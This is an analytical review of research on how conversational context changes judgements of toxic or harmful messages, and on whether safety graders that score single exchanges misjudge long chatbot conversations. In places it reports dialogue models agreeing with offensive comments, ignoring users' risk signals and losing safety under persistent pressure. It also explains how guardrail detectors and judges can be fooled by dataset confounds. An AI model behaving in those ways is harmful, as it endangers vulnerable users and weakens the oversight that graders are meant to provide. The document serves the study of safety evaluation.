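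The 44 per cent rate is imprecise because it comes from only 16 comments, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 67 per cent. Some of the 13 changes are probably noise, because different people judged the comments in each condition, with only three judging each comment. Suppose one reader in three would call a certain comment toxic, whether or not they saw its parent. A panel of three readers would then label it toxic 26 per cent of the time, so two separate panels would disagree 38 per cent of the time. If 34 of the 250 comments were like this and the rest were clear-cut, the panels would disagree on about 13 labels even if context had no effect. The experiment did not include a second group reading the comments alone, which would have shown how many labels change between groups when the context stays the same.

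The direction of the changes is also uncertain. If changes in either direction were equally likely, thirteen changes would split nine to four or more unevenly about 27 per cent of the time. However, the team's one-sided rank test found a significant increase in toxicity.

A larger sample gives better evidence of whether context raises or lowers the number of comments judged toxic. Workers labelled 10,000 comments alone and another 10,000 with the parent comment and title. They found 59 toxic comments (0.6 per cent) in the first set and 151 (1.5 per cent) in the second. If both sets contained the same number of comments that are toxic in context, workers who saw no context found at most 59 of every 151, or 39 per cent. This is close to the 44 per cent from the small sample, and random changes in individual labels can't easily explain the difference between the two sets. The estimate also assumes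 that the two groups of workers were equally strict. The team trained classifiers on these comments too, and found no evidence that adding the parent comment improved them.

### Larger samples and opposite directions

Much of the same team then studied comments on news sites. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments that raters had already judged without context and had five new raters judge each one with its parent comment. The toxic-or-not label stayed the same for 94.7 per cent of comments, almost exactly the Wikipedia figure, but this time context mostly made comments seem less toxic. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3 per cent of the comments and rose for 9.6 per cent. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own, but the parent comment asked for the title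 of a film with "hell out" in its name. Xenos and colleagues described their result as consistent with the earlier one, although context had shifted judgements in the opposite direction in the earlier study.

Yue and Vance (2026) reanalysed the replies in this dataset in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. The original raters had called 7.2 per cent of the replies toxic, while raters who saw the parent comment called only 1.2 per cent toxic. So at most one in six of the replies judged toxic alone were also judged toxic in context. Context may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of labels came from different projects with different raters. Small changes in the share of toxic votes are even weaker evidence of an effect of context, because most comments in the source corpus had four raters, and a panel of five cannot reproduce a share of one in four.

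In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) kept the raters more similar between conditions by recruiting from the same pool of crowdworkers for two rounds, about three months apart. The workers labelled 8,018 tweets, once with all the preceding tweets the team could retrieve and once without them. They called 1,472 tweets (18 per cent) abusive without context and 800 (10 per cent) with it. In one exchange, a user jokingly rehearses a furious, swearing phone call to somebody who has ignored an email. Another user continues the joke with an imagined answer about hanging up, which contains just as much swearing and looks abusive only when read without the first tweet.

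*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) reports that 1,070 of these labels changed when workers saw the context. Together with the totals, this implies that about 870 tweets changed from abusive to not abusive, about 200 changed the other way, and about 600 were labelled abusive both times. Workers therefore identified 75 per cent of the tweets that were abusive in context without seeing that context, but only 41 per cent of the tweets labelled abusive without context kept that label.

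One member of that team reread all 1,070 cases to find out why the labels had changed. Context was needed in 55 per cent of them. In 31 per cent, the workers had misjudged the tweet in one of the two rounds, and the context should have made no difference. The other 14 per cent were unclear with or without context. If these proportions are right, context really changed the verdict for about 7 per cent of the tweets instead of 13. The proportions rest on one reader's opinion, but they confirm that a raw count of changed labels can considerably overstate the effect of context.

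The largest effect comes from a study of hate speech and of counter-speech, in which people challenge or condemn somebody else's hate. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each a parent and a reply. Separate groups of crowdworkers labelled the replies as hate, counter-hate or neutral, with and without the parent, and the team discarded annotations from the least reliable workers. Of the replies that were hate in context, 57.4 per cent had the same label without it. For counter-hate the figure was only 26.2 per cent, and a further 18.7 per cent of those replies looked like hate. "You're a sick person" looks like an attack when read alone, but it opposes one when it answers an abusive message. (The text of the paper describes these changes in the reverse direction, but the percentages add up to 100 for each label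 given with the parent.)

Weighting these figures by how common each label was shows that judgements changed for about 38 per cent of comments overall. Yu and colleagues write that judgements change for most comments, which is true of counter-hate comments but not of the whole sample.

| Study | Messages | Labels that changed | Harmful in context and found without it | Harmful without context and confirmed with it |
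|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5% | 44% | 64% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news-site comments | 5% | Not reported | At most 17% of replies |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 13% | 75% | 41% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies | About 38% (three labels) | 57% (hate) | About 64% (hate) |

In all four experiments, differences between raters or between occasions could be mistaken for an effect of context. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation*, controlled for this best. Ten experienced annotators labelled 10,759 YouTube comments from discussions under videos about COVID-19, first in complete threads and two weeks later in random order without context. All ten took part in both rounds, but nobody labelled the same comment twice. Two annotators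 judged each comment in each round, so the team could compare agreement between annotators as well as the labels they chose.

Eight of the ten annotators agreed more with the others when they had the thread, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014) that suggests long threads don't merely tire or distract annotators. Without context, the annotators were also more likely to find no hate speech, especially in comments that incited violence, so they missed harm in the most serious category. In the tweets, the lack of context mostly made annotators see abuse that wasn't there.

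### Why the reported rates differ

Much of the variation comes from how researchers chose the messages. Let p be the share of messages that are harmful in context, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates of labels given without context. The share of labels that change is then

p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p) · FPR.

In the small Wikipedia sample, p is 6.4 per cent, TPR is 44 per cent and FPR is 1.7 per cent, so context changes 5.2 per cent of the labels, as observed. Yu and colleagues selected pairs in which the parent or the reply contained a word from a list of hate terms, and 28 per cent of their replies were hate in context. If the Wikipedia TPR and FPR applied to a sample with that much harm, 17 per cent of the labels would change. Readers without context would still miss the same share of the harmful replies, but more labels would change because more replies would be harmful.

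The choice of labels also affects the measured rate. Yu and colleagues count a reply as changed if it moves from neutral to counter-hate, which the other experiments did not distinguish. Merging those two labels reduces the share of changed replies in their data from about 38 to 21 per cent. After adjustment for both sampling and labels, the Wikipedia and Reddit results are fairly close, at 17 and 21 per cent, although the published rates differ sevenfold.

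Selection can also remove harmful posts from a sample. Menini and colleagues used an existing collection of tweets, many of which had disappeared by the time they looked for the surrounding threads. They recovered 55 per cent of the tweets originally labelled not abusive but only 39 per cent of those labelled abusive, perhaps because Twitter had suspended some of the accounts. The worst abuse may therefore be missing from their data.

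The effect of context length is less certain. Pavlopoulos and colleagues first showed workers all the earlier comments, but the workers tended to ignore them. The team then showed only the parent comment and the title, and asked whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic. This question encouraged workers to read the parent, though it may also have made them look for toxicity. In the Twitter data, context lowered the share of tweets judged abusive from 20 to 12 per cent when there was one earlier tweet, from 18 to 10 per cent when there were two to five, and from 14 to 6 per cent when there were six or more. The relative fall grew from 42 to 56 per cent, but tweets late in long threads were also judged abusive less often when read alone. Each group contained different tweets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

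What counts as harm helps to explain which way context shifts judgements. Among workers who read tweets alone, the correlation between profanity and an abusive label was 0.77. It dropped to 0.39 when they could see the conversation, which often showed friends joking. On Wikipedia, several of the comments that the team found hard to judge were politely worded but sarcastic in context. Missing context seems to cause false alarms when harmless messages contain rude words, and misses when harmful messages contain none. Modern assistants rarely swear, so their replies are more like the polite comments, and misses are probably the greater problem. This is an inference from how people write to each other, and none of these experiments tested it on assistants.

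An evaluator who compares only overall rates of toxicity could wrongly conclude that context makes no difference, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated 2,520 statements about eight social groups, first alone and then with surrounding comments written by GPT-4o. The toxic share was 40 per cent in both conditions, but the added comments tended to make statements about Muslims, Black people and women seem more toxic, and statements about the other five groups less so. The team requested one harmful and one benign context for each statement, so the experiment does not measure how often context matters in real conversations.

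### Early evidence from dialogue models

Two datasets from 2021 applied the same idea to the replies of dialogue models. ToxiChat, which Baheti and colleagues built from 2,000 Reddit threads, includes replies by DialoGPT (a model trained on Reddit conversations) and GPT-3. The researchers chose half the threads at random and half because a classifier had rated the last comment offensive. Five crowdworkers judged each thread, and a reply counted as offensive if at least two of them said so.

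By that standard, 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies and 389 of GPT-3's were offensive. Most were offensive on their own, but some were offensive only because they agreed with an offensive comment. Both models agreed with offensive comments almost twice as often as with safe ones. Reddit users showed this tendency more strongly, agreeing with 42 per cent of offensive comments and 13 per cent of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment often don't reply, so a model trained on the replies learns mostly from people who approve.

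DialoGPT's developers removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. Only 3 per cent of its offensive replies contained a term from a list of 378 profanities and similar expressions, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-3 and 66 per cent for Reddit users. The filtering evidently reduced swearing but did not eliminate offensive replies, and a grader that relies on rude words would have missed nearly all of them. But the human labels are uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers who labelled the replies scored 0.32 on whether a model's reply was offensive and 0.18 on whether it agreed with earlier comments.

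Sun and colleagues built the DiaSafety dataset from replies judged safe when read alone. It covers more kinds of harm, including replies that ignore a user's suicidal thoughts. Given only the reply, Perspective had an F1 score of 11.5 per cent for unsafe cases and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had 9.9 per cent, compared with 48.1 per cent for random guessing.

These low scores follow almost directly from how the team selected the replies. A grader that agreed perfectly with people who read the replies alone would have found none of the unsafe cases. The result confirms that such cases exist and that the two classifiers had no other way of recognising them, but it doesn't show how common they are. When the team added the user's message to the input, Perspective's score on unsafe cases rose to 57.7 per cent, while its score on safe ones fell from 70.2 to 58.8 per cent. Sun and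 colleagues attribute the gain to toxic language in some of the users' messages. A grader that reacts to such language will also flag a safe reply to a toxic message, which would explain the fall.

The reference labels are least reliable for some of the most serious cases. Annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.24) on whether a reply ignored a risk to the user's health. For unauthorised medical advice and agreement with toxic messages, the team mostly used automatic labels, which matched human judgements in 92 to 93 per cent of a checked sample.

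DialoGPT and GPT-3 continued Reddit threads much as Reddit users might have, whereas developers now train assistants to avoid offensive replies. The counts from 2021 therefore don't show how often current models produce them. DiaSafety contains only single exchanges, so it provides no evidence about harm that builds up over many turns. The human judgements in *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) are more recent, but they are about users' requests rather than models' replies.

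Language-model judges that receive the earlier messages don't necessarily respond to them as people do. In the news comments that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled, raters who saw only the replies labelled them toxic 2.5 times as often when the parent comment was toxic as when it was harmless. Yue and Vance report that this ratio rose to 3.4 for raters who also saw the parent comment, but fell from 1.5 to 1.2 for Claude Haiku 5.5 when it was given the parent comment.

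## Evidence that models are misgraded in long conversations

To measure how often per-utterance grading goes wrong with dialogue models, an evaluator could grade the same transcripts twice, once giving the grader a single exchange at a time and once giving it the whole conversation. Both passes use the same model and rubric, and the evaluator chooses the threshold for each pass on separate transcripts. Clinicians or other experts then read every conversation in full, without knowing the scores, and decide whether the assistant did harm. The evaluator compares the grades from both passes with these verdicts.

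Suppose the experts find 100 conversations harmful, and the grader flags 70 of them when it reads one turn at a time and 80 when it reads each conversation whole. Reading the whole conversation may have added ten correct flags and lost none, or added 25 and lost 15. Evaluators would therefore need to report the conversations on which the two methods disagree, and do the same for harmless conversations to count false alarms. They would also need to choose transcripts regardless of how the individual exchanges look, whereas Sun and colleagues kept only replies that looked safe on their own.

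Comparing grades on the same transcripts separates the grader's errors from changes in the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that under persistent user pressure, safety fell to as little as 15 per cent in the longest conversations, and that a safe first reply did not reliably predict safe replies later. These results are a good reason to test long conversations, but they aren't evidence of misgrading, because a per-utterance classifier can catch failures that occur late.

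None of the studies below has every part of this design, though several have most of it.

### Mental-health conversations graded at both levels

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, come closest to testing whether models are misgraded in long conversations. They had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance. These simulated users talked to nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations with a median of eight turns. One judge model rated each exchange from 1 to 10 on several kinds of risk, without receiving the earlier turns. Another judge model used the same rubric to rate each conversation as a whole. A conversation's average turn score correlated at 0.87 with its whole-conversation score.

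That correlation is high. When the team had a model from a different developer rate the whole conversations again, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 on a combined index of risk. Removing the history and averaging over turns therefore lowered agreement only slightly more than changing the judge did. Some of the drop from removing the history and averaging may also come from a difference between judges, because the team used a smaller model to rate single exchanges than to rate whole conversations.

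Turn averages can correlate strongly with conversation scores and still contain errors that matter for a safety figure. If every turn average were three points below the conversation score, the correlation would be perfect, but a fixed threshold applied to the turn averages would miss many harmful conversations. Large differences between chatbots also raise the correlation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour and the next best model averaged 3.02, a gap that a fairly crude grader could detect.

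The stopping rule probably helped the turn scores too. The simulated user stopped once it judged that the chatbot had clearly failed, or after ten turns. Many of the harmful conversations therefore contain at least one openly bad reply, where the two kinds of score should agree. When the team later continued the shortened conversations to ten turns, the outcomes changed little, but the simulated users had still been steering towards recognisable failures. In at least 518 of the 810 conversations, some exchange scored 7 or more when graded without the conversation history.

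Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language-model judge score each turn with a clinical rubric and no conversation history. Its scores rose as the conversations went on, and it rated at least one exchange as seriously concerning in most of them. These results suggest that at least one type of single-turn grader can detect this kind of harm, although the team concludes that it is "largely invisible" to filters that check single responses. A filter for toxic language might well have missed these exchanges, but the team did not test one.

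The human checks cover each level separately. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 single exchanges, and their ratings correlated 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with each other's. One psychiatrist on the team rated 270 conversations as wholes, and agreement with the conversation-level judge was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The comparison that would settle the matter is between the turn scores and the psychiatrist's verdicts. The two known figures put only loose limits on it. If T is the turn average, C the conversation score and H the psychiatrist's rating, the correlation between T and H must lie within

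r(T,C) · r(C,H) ± √[(1 − r(T,C)²)(1 − r(C,H)²)].

If we treat 0.73 as an ordinary correlation and assume that 0.87 also holds for the 270 conversations, the correlation between the turn scores and the psychiatrist's ratings could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.97. The turn scores could therefore agree with the psychiatrist better than the conversation scores do, or much worse. The actual correlation can be calculated without new ratings, because those 270 conversations already have turn scores, conversation scores and the psychiatrist's ratings. However, the psychiatrist is a weak reference, being the only rater and having helped design the study.

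For *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists labelled 662 simulated transcripts turn by turn, marking where a user showed a risk of self-harm or of harming others. The team tested an automatic detector on 400 of the transcripts. It found 57 per cent of the risky turns but 92 per cent of the risky conversations.

Much of the gap between 57 and 92 per cent comes from timing. A flag that comes one turn late counts as a miss for that turn but as a success for the conversation. Of 264 risky conversations, the detector first raised a flag at the same turn as the psychologists in 146, earlier in 5, later in 92 and never in 21. The gap does not prove that grading by turns fails, because the detector received all the earlier turns in both cases.

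When more than one psychologist judged a conversation risky, they agreed on the turn where the risk began in only 61 per cent of cases. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual turns. Low per-turn accuracy can therefore result from uncertain reference labels as well as from a poor grader.

The rule for combining the psychologists' labels mattered even more. The team counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist did, and by that standard 84 per cent of the detector's flags for harm to others were correct. When the team required a majority, the figure for the same flags on the same transcripts fell to 55 per cent. The study concerns danger signs in users' messages, so it offers only indirect evidence about grading a chatbot's replies.

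### Companion apps and eating disorders

In research on companion apps, counting conversations instead of user turns can change a figure sixfold. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 114 real conversations from Character.AI and Replika for signs that users were becoming emotionally overreliant. At least one sign appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but in only 9.8 per cent of the users' turns. Harm to the relationship was much less common than these signs, and whether a sign mattered depended on what accompanied it, such as distress or the loss of other support. A grader that flagged every sign would therefore raise many false alarms.

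Most other studies grade at only one level. *AICompanionBench* (2026) uses judge models to decide whether a segment of a companion conversation is safe overall, while *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* labels each Replika reply as harmful or not. Neither study shows what grading at the other level would have found.

Two studies of mental-health safety collected ratings of whole conversations, but not the ratings of single exchanges needed for comparison. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had six clinicians and a judge model rate simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, using the same questions and instructions. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, had three clinicians rate each of 30 conversations independently. The clinicians still disagreed after calibration sessions, especially about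 how to balance different approaches to safety. Either team could complete the comparison by having its judge grade the same transcripts one exchange at a time.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) instead defends grading each exchange without the conversation history. Its scenarios, drawn from real cases, include anorexia, psychosis and suicide. The chatbots received the full conversation, but the grader received one exchange and a description of the scenario. The researchers withheld the history, arguing that a model's earlier behaviour would influence the judgement of its current reply.

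Whether that is leakage depends on the construct. The chatbot's earlier mistakes are a distraction if the researchers want to know whether a reply suits the user's latest message, but they are part of the evidence if the question is whether the chatbot has encouraged a user's decline over several turns. The scenario description restores some context, including facts about the user that a transcript might lack, but it also includes the expected outcome, which neither the chatbot nor an ordinary grader would know.

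For eating disorders, the available human verdicts concern single exchanges. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a specialist clinician who co-authored the paper reviewed 268 prompt-reply pairs. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) also tests only first replies, because real multi-turn conversations with reliable information about the user are hard to obtain. *Safer for Whom?* warns that its results may overestimate safety in actual use, since safety may decline as a conversation continues, and that language-model judges may rate replies as safer than clinicians would. The first warning is about how chatbots behave and the second is about how a judge grades a single reply, so neither measures how the missing turns affect a score.

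### Counselling sessions that experts coded turn by turn

Besides their proof about lost information, Dutta and Kandala tried two measures on real transcripts from AnnoMI, a set of demonstrations of motivational interviewing, in which a therapist helps clients find their own reasons to change. Experts had labelled each session as good or poor and coded every utterance. After excluding two short sessions, they had 110 good sessions and 21 poor ones.

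The per-turn measure was the share of the therapist's turns that asked a question or reflected the client's words back. It averaged 60 per cent in good sessions and 29 per cent in poor ones. The temporal measure of the client's resistance was the share of statements against change in the first half of the session minus the share in the second half, so a positive value meant that resistance had fallen.

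In the results below, d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poor session scores worse on the measure than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | d | AUROC | Poor sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's turns | 1.60 | 0.865 | 19 of 21 | 55 of 110 |
| Change in client's resistance | 0.46 | 0.608 | 7 of 21 | 13 of 110 |
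| Either measure | – | – | 19 of 21 | 55 of 110 |

The temporal measure found no poor session that the per-turn measure missed. Even its ability to separate the groups is uncertain, because the difference was significant in one standard test (p = 0.037) but not in another that makes fewer assumptions (p = 0.112).

Dutta and Kandala defend the temporal measure by pointing out that it produced fewer false alarms, 12 per cent against 50 for the per-turn measure. This is a weak defence, because the false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, and they chose the temporal threshold on the same sessions they tested it on. If the scores in each group were normally distributed with equal spread, a stricter threshold could bring the per-turn measure's rate down to 12 per cent too, and it would still flag about two-thirds of the poor sessions, twice as many as the temporal measure.

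Their other defence is better. The per-turn measure depends on trained coders, who presumably could see the rest of the session when they coded each utterance. An automatic grader that receives one exchange has neither their training nor their context. The comparison is therefore between two summaries of expert coding, so it has little bearing on how a per-utterance classifier would have done.

The choice of reference also favored the measure. Asking questions and reflecting are central skills of motivational interviewing, so experts' ratings of a session's quality partly reflect how often the therapist used them. Harm may have no such simple marker. For example, the assistant in the tablets conversation would score highly on a count of warm and attentive replies.

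In AnnoMI, the measure of change over time was no more informative than an average of local scores. This counts against the thesis that any such measure must be more informative, but Dutta and Kandala defend the weaker thesis that an evaluator can't support a claim about timing or accumulation without evidence of it. An average that predicts well doesn't refute that. The two poor sessions that the per-turn measure missed illustrate the point. In one, the client made 37 neutral statements in a row before showing any sign of motivation. In the other, a smoker who began with strong motivation gradually lost it. Both failures developed over time, yet the temporal measure missed them too, because it tracked only growing resistance.

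### Rankings of models in single-turn and multi-turn tests

Another approach is to compare how models rank on single messages and in longer conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations. Both sets cover the same ten areas of risk, such as privacy, spending and meeting strangers. A judge model scored each single reply and each complete conversation from −2 (clearly enables the risk) to +2 (safe and helpful).

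In one conversation, a teenager wants to climb a livestreamer's ranking of fans by sending paid gifts. In the third message, the teenager reveals having borrowed from a classmate and secretly used the family's money. In the fourth, the teenager says only that the stream starts again tonight and that they want to send more gifts. A cheerful reply to the fourth message looks much worse to someone who has read the third.

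The models' rankings on the two tracks correlated at 0.73, but some models moved a long way.

| Model | Single-turn score (rank) | Multi-turn score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1.14 (1st) | 0.65 (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.71 (3rd) | −0.22 (8th) |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.46 (6th) | 1.31 (1st) |

Chance is unlikely to explain these reversals, since the 95 per cent intervals for GLM-4-32B don't overlap with those of either other model on either track. The overall correlation overstates how closely the tracks agree on the better models. The same four models take the last four places on both tracks, but among the other nine, the correlation between the two rankings is only 0.20. Leaving out the weakest models is bound to lower the correlation somewhat, but developers choosing between reasonably safe models have to make this narrower comparison.

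The tracks use different items, so the reversals don't show that any reply was misgraded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the scores doesn't estimate the effect of adding turns. GLM-4-32B may handle the situations in the multi-turn track better. The judge also received all the text it needed on both tracks. To test per-utterance grading, the team could have the same judge score each of the 5,200 replies from its multi-turn conversations with only the message before it.

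One annotator checked the judge's scores on only 100 single replies and 50 conversations, and gave the same score in 73 per cent of cases. In 38 of the 40 disagreements, the judge was stricter. The sample included no GLM models, so nobody checked the scores of the model that rose from sixth place to first.

### Datasets in which something else reveals the label

A grader designed for whole conversations can score well on a test for reasons unrelated to harm, so its score may be weaker evidence of misgrading than it seems. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports an extreme case in a published set of 1,800 conversations based on CoSafe, a safety dataset of multi-turn dialogues. All 750 positives, in which the harm develops gradually, have three user turns, while all 1,050 negatives have one, so counting turns separates the two groups perfectly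 (AUROC 1.0).

The team's own score, a weighted sum of three signals including how far the conversation drifts from its starting point, reached 0.9999. A conversation with only one turn cannot drift. A judge model that received the full transcripts scored only 0.66, but many of the negatives are direct harmful requests, which a judge that correctly recognises harm will also flag. An evaluator using this dataset could easily conclude that counting turns works better than judging content.

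To remove the effect of length, Mishra and colleagues kept the positives and replaced the negatives with 132 harmless three-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The AUROC of their weighted score fell from 0.9999 to 0.083, far below chance. The harmless conversations usually scored higher than the positives because ordinary users change the subject more than people pursuing a single harmful aim.

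They then built a dataset, CRA-Bench, in which every conversation has eight user turns and each harmful conversation has a harmless counterpart on a matched topic. A classifier can't use length to tell the two apart, but it can still use wording, because a program generated the conversations from a small set of templates. When the team had a language model paraphrase the templates, the AUROC of their original detector dropped from 0.993 to 0.829. In one of the three families of conversations, ranking by the highest drift at any turn gave an AUROC of 0.000. This is as suspicious as a perfect score, because reversing the ranking would perfectly separate harmful from harmless conversations using a property that isn't harm.

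For a more realistic test, Mishra and colleagues trained detectors on the paraphrased version of CRA-Bench and applied them to conversations that people had written. The positives were the same 750 from CoSafe, and the negatives were 222 ShareGPT conversations. Each had three user turns. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.929, which the team took as evidence that it had learned features of gradual escalation that carry over to real attacks.

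Even when the conversations are equal in length, their source still reveals the label, because every positive comes from one collection and every negative from another. The collections may differ in subject, writing style and the model that wrote the replies, and a detector could use any of these differences. The weighted sum scored 0.063, so reversing it would rank a conversation from CoSafe above one from ShareGPT about 94 per cent of the time, which suggests that the collections are easy to tell apart. A fair test would need harmful and harmless conversations from the same source.

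The high AUROC is also weak evidence of how the detector would perform in use. The original version of the detector flagged only 21 per cent of the human-written positives at the threshold chosen on CRA-Bench. A detector can rank conversations well and still miss most of the harmful ones if its scores shift between datasets.

Even without these flaws, the comparisons would provide little evidence about per-utterance classifiers, because the main comparisons don't include any. The turn-level baseline in CRA-Bench uses the highest topic drift value, which isn't a harm score. Llama Guard and the other guard models received full transcripts. Mishra and colleagues argue that filters miss harm when they check one turn at a time, but their experiments compare ways of scoring the whole conversation.

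*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of mixed sources by pairing conversations about the same image. The conversations in each pair share most of their structure but differ in the user's intent. For example, asking which rocks on a cliff might give way is sensible from someone planning a safe hike, but alarming from someone who has asked about pushing a person off. In half of the design, only the first message differs and the later ones stay much the same, which is close to the matched pairs in Dutta and Kandala's proof.

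MTMCS-Bench also excludes every conversation in which any single turn was directly unsafe, so a per-utterance classifier's failure rate would reflect that selection, as it did in Sun and colleagues' dataset. The benchmark is therefore well suited to comparing input windows, but not to estimating how often misgrading happens in practice.

### The size and direction of the error

No study here reports a true or false positive rate for a per-utterance classifier against human verdicts on whole conversations with a dialogue model, so any percentage for how many harmful conversations such graders miss would be a guess. Squaring the correlations from the simulated mental-health conversations gives the closest thing to an estimate. Turn averages left 24 per cent of the variance in conversation scores unexplained, and a second judge of whole conversations left 17 per cent. The seven-point difference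 is small, and roughly measures how much explained variance is lost through missing history and averaging. It applies to conversations in which the chatbot usually ended up saying something openly bad. A conversation like the one about the tablets, where every reply sounds kind, would be an exception, and a few exceptions barely affect a correlation.

Whether turn-level graders tend to miss harm or raise false alarms is easier to argue than to measure. Misses are more likely when a reply is mild on its own but harmful because of the conversation it adds to. False alarms are more likely when a grader treats every sign of attachment or distress as harmful. A judge's general strictness can outweigh both effects. Wang and colleagues' judge was harsher than their annotator, while *Safer for Whom?* suggests that judges may be too lenient. Comparing a turn-level grader with people can't separate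 its strictness from the effect of seeing only one turn, unless the same grader is also tested on whole conversations.

A model's verdict on the whole conversation cannot replace a human one either. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026), two people checked 182 conversations that the paper's automatic procedure had labelled unsafe. Both confirmed the label in 84 per cent of cases where an experiment had also traced the unsafe reply to particular words of the user, but in only 42 per cent of cases where the label rested on models' judgements alone. If an evaluator used labels based only on models' judgements as the reference, a turn-level grader that passed a harmless conversation would often appear to have missed harm, and the estimated miss rate would be too high.

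If per-utterance grading misses about one harmful conversation in ten, roughly 140 harmful conversations identified by experts would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. AnnoMI had only 21 poor sessions, so the detection rate of the temporal measure could be anywhere between 14 and 52 per cent. Until someone does this with a dialogue model, the evidence supports only the conclusion that turn-by-turn grading with a capable judge can rank conversations reasonably well when the failures are visible in single exchanges. Its accuracy on other failures is unknown.

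## How turn scores become a verdict on a model, and how errors pass through

A per-utterance classifier returns ten scores for a ten-turn conversation, but a safety report usually gives one figure for a whole model. The evaluator therefore needs an aggregation rule to combine turn scores into a verdict on a conversation or a model. Different rules measure different things, so the choice of rule matters even if the classifier never makes a mistake. If the classifier does make mistakes, the rule also influences how many of them affect the figure.

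### What each rule estimates

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of a conversation's n replies and τ the threshold for a flag. An evaluator can choose among rules such as these:

| Rule | Result for the conversation | What it estimates across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Any turn flagged | Harmful if at least one score reaches τ | How often a conversation contains a harmful reply |
| Highest score | The largest of s₁, …, sₙ | How bad the worst reply is |
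| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | How harmful the average reply is |
| Last turn | sₙ | How harmful the model is when the conversation stops |

Comparing the highest turn score with τ gives the same verdicts as flagging any turn that reaches τ. The results differ only when the evaluator reports the highest score itself.

Suppose a model tells a parent to give a child the adult dose of paracetamol, then corrects itself in its next and final reply. The any-turn rule counts this conversation as harmful, and the last-turn rule counts it as harmless. Published benchmarks also treat such cases differently. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations that include images, has a judge assess all the replies, and a later correction doesn't cancel unsafe advice. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark for Chinese adolescents, a later correction does affect the conversation's score. Both approaches are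 defensible, but they define different constructs. The first concerns whether the user ever received dangerous advice, and the second gives some weight to how the conversation turned out.

The mean suits harm that persists over many turns, such as steady flattery. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that turn averages closely matched whole-conversation scores, which is some evidence for using the mean. But it is a poor way to find a single dangerous reply. If one reply out of twenty scores 0.95 and the other nineteen each score 0.02, the mean is only about 0.07.

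*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies its pass marks to turn averages but also reports survival, the share of conversations that reach the tenth turn without a failure. The method comes from medical statistics, where it estimates how many patients are still alive after a given time. It can fairly compare models whose conversations differ in length, as long as conversations that stop early are no riskier than those that continue.

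The rule for combining turn scores can greatly change a published figure. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs different multi-turn benchmarks in a common format, notes that some benchmarks average the turns and others take the worst one. On an instruction-following test where higher scores are better, the model GLM-5 scored 7 per cent when the toolkit took the lowest score within and across turns, and 95 per cent when it took the highest. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, so the main risk is in comparing figures from papers that used different rules.

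The evaluator also has to choose how to combine conversations. Suppose one conversation has 50 turns, ten of them flagged, and nine others have five turns each and no flags. Pooling all the turns gives 10 flags in 95 turns, or 10.5 per cent. Averaging the ten conversations' flag rates gives 2 per cent, because the long conversation then counts no more than a short one.

### False alarms in long conversations

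Under the any-turn rule, every extra turn is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless n-turn conversations with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless turns (f), a rule that flags a conversation for a single flagged turn will flag 33 per cent of harmless 20-turn conversations and 64 per cent of harmless 50-turn ones. To bring the rate for 20-turn conversations down to 2 per cent, the evaluator would have to raise the threshold until the grader wrongly flagged only one harmless turn in a thousand, and the grader would then miss more harm. Requiring two flagged turns would reduce the rate for 20-turn conversations from 33 to 6 per cent, but would miss conversations with a single harmful reply.

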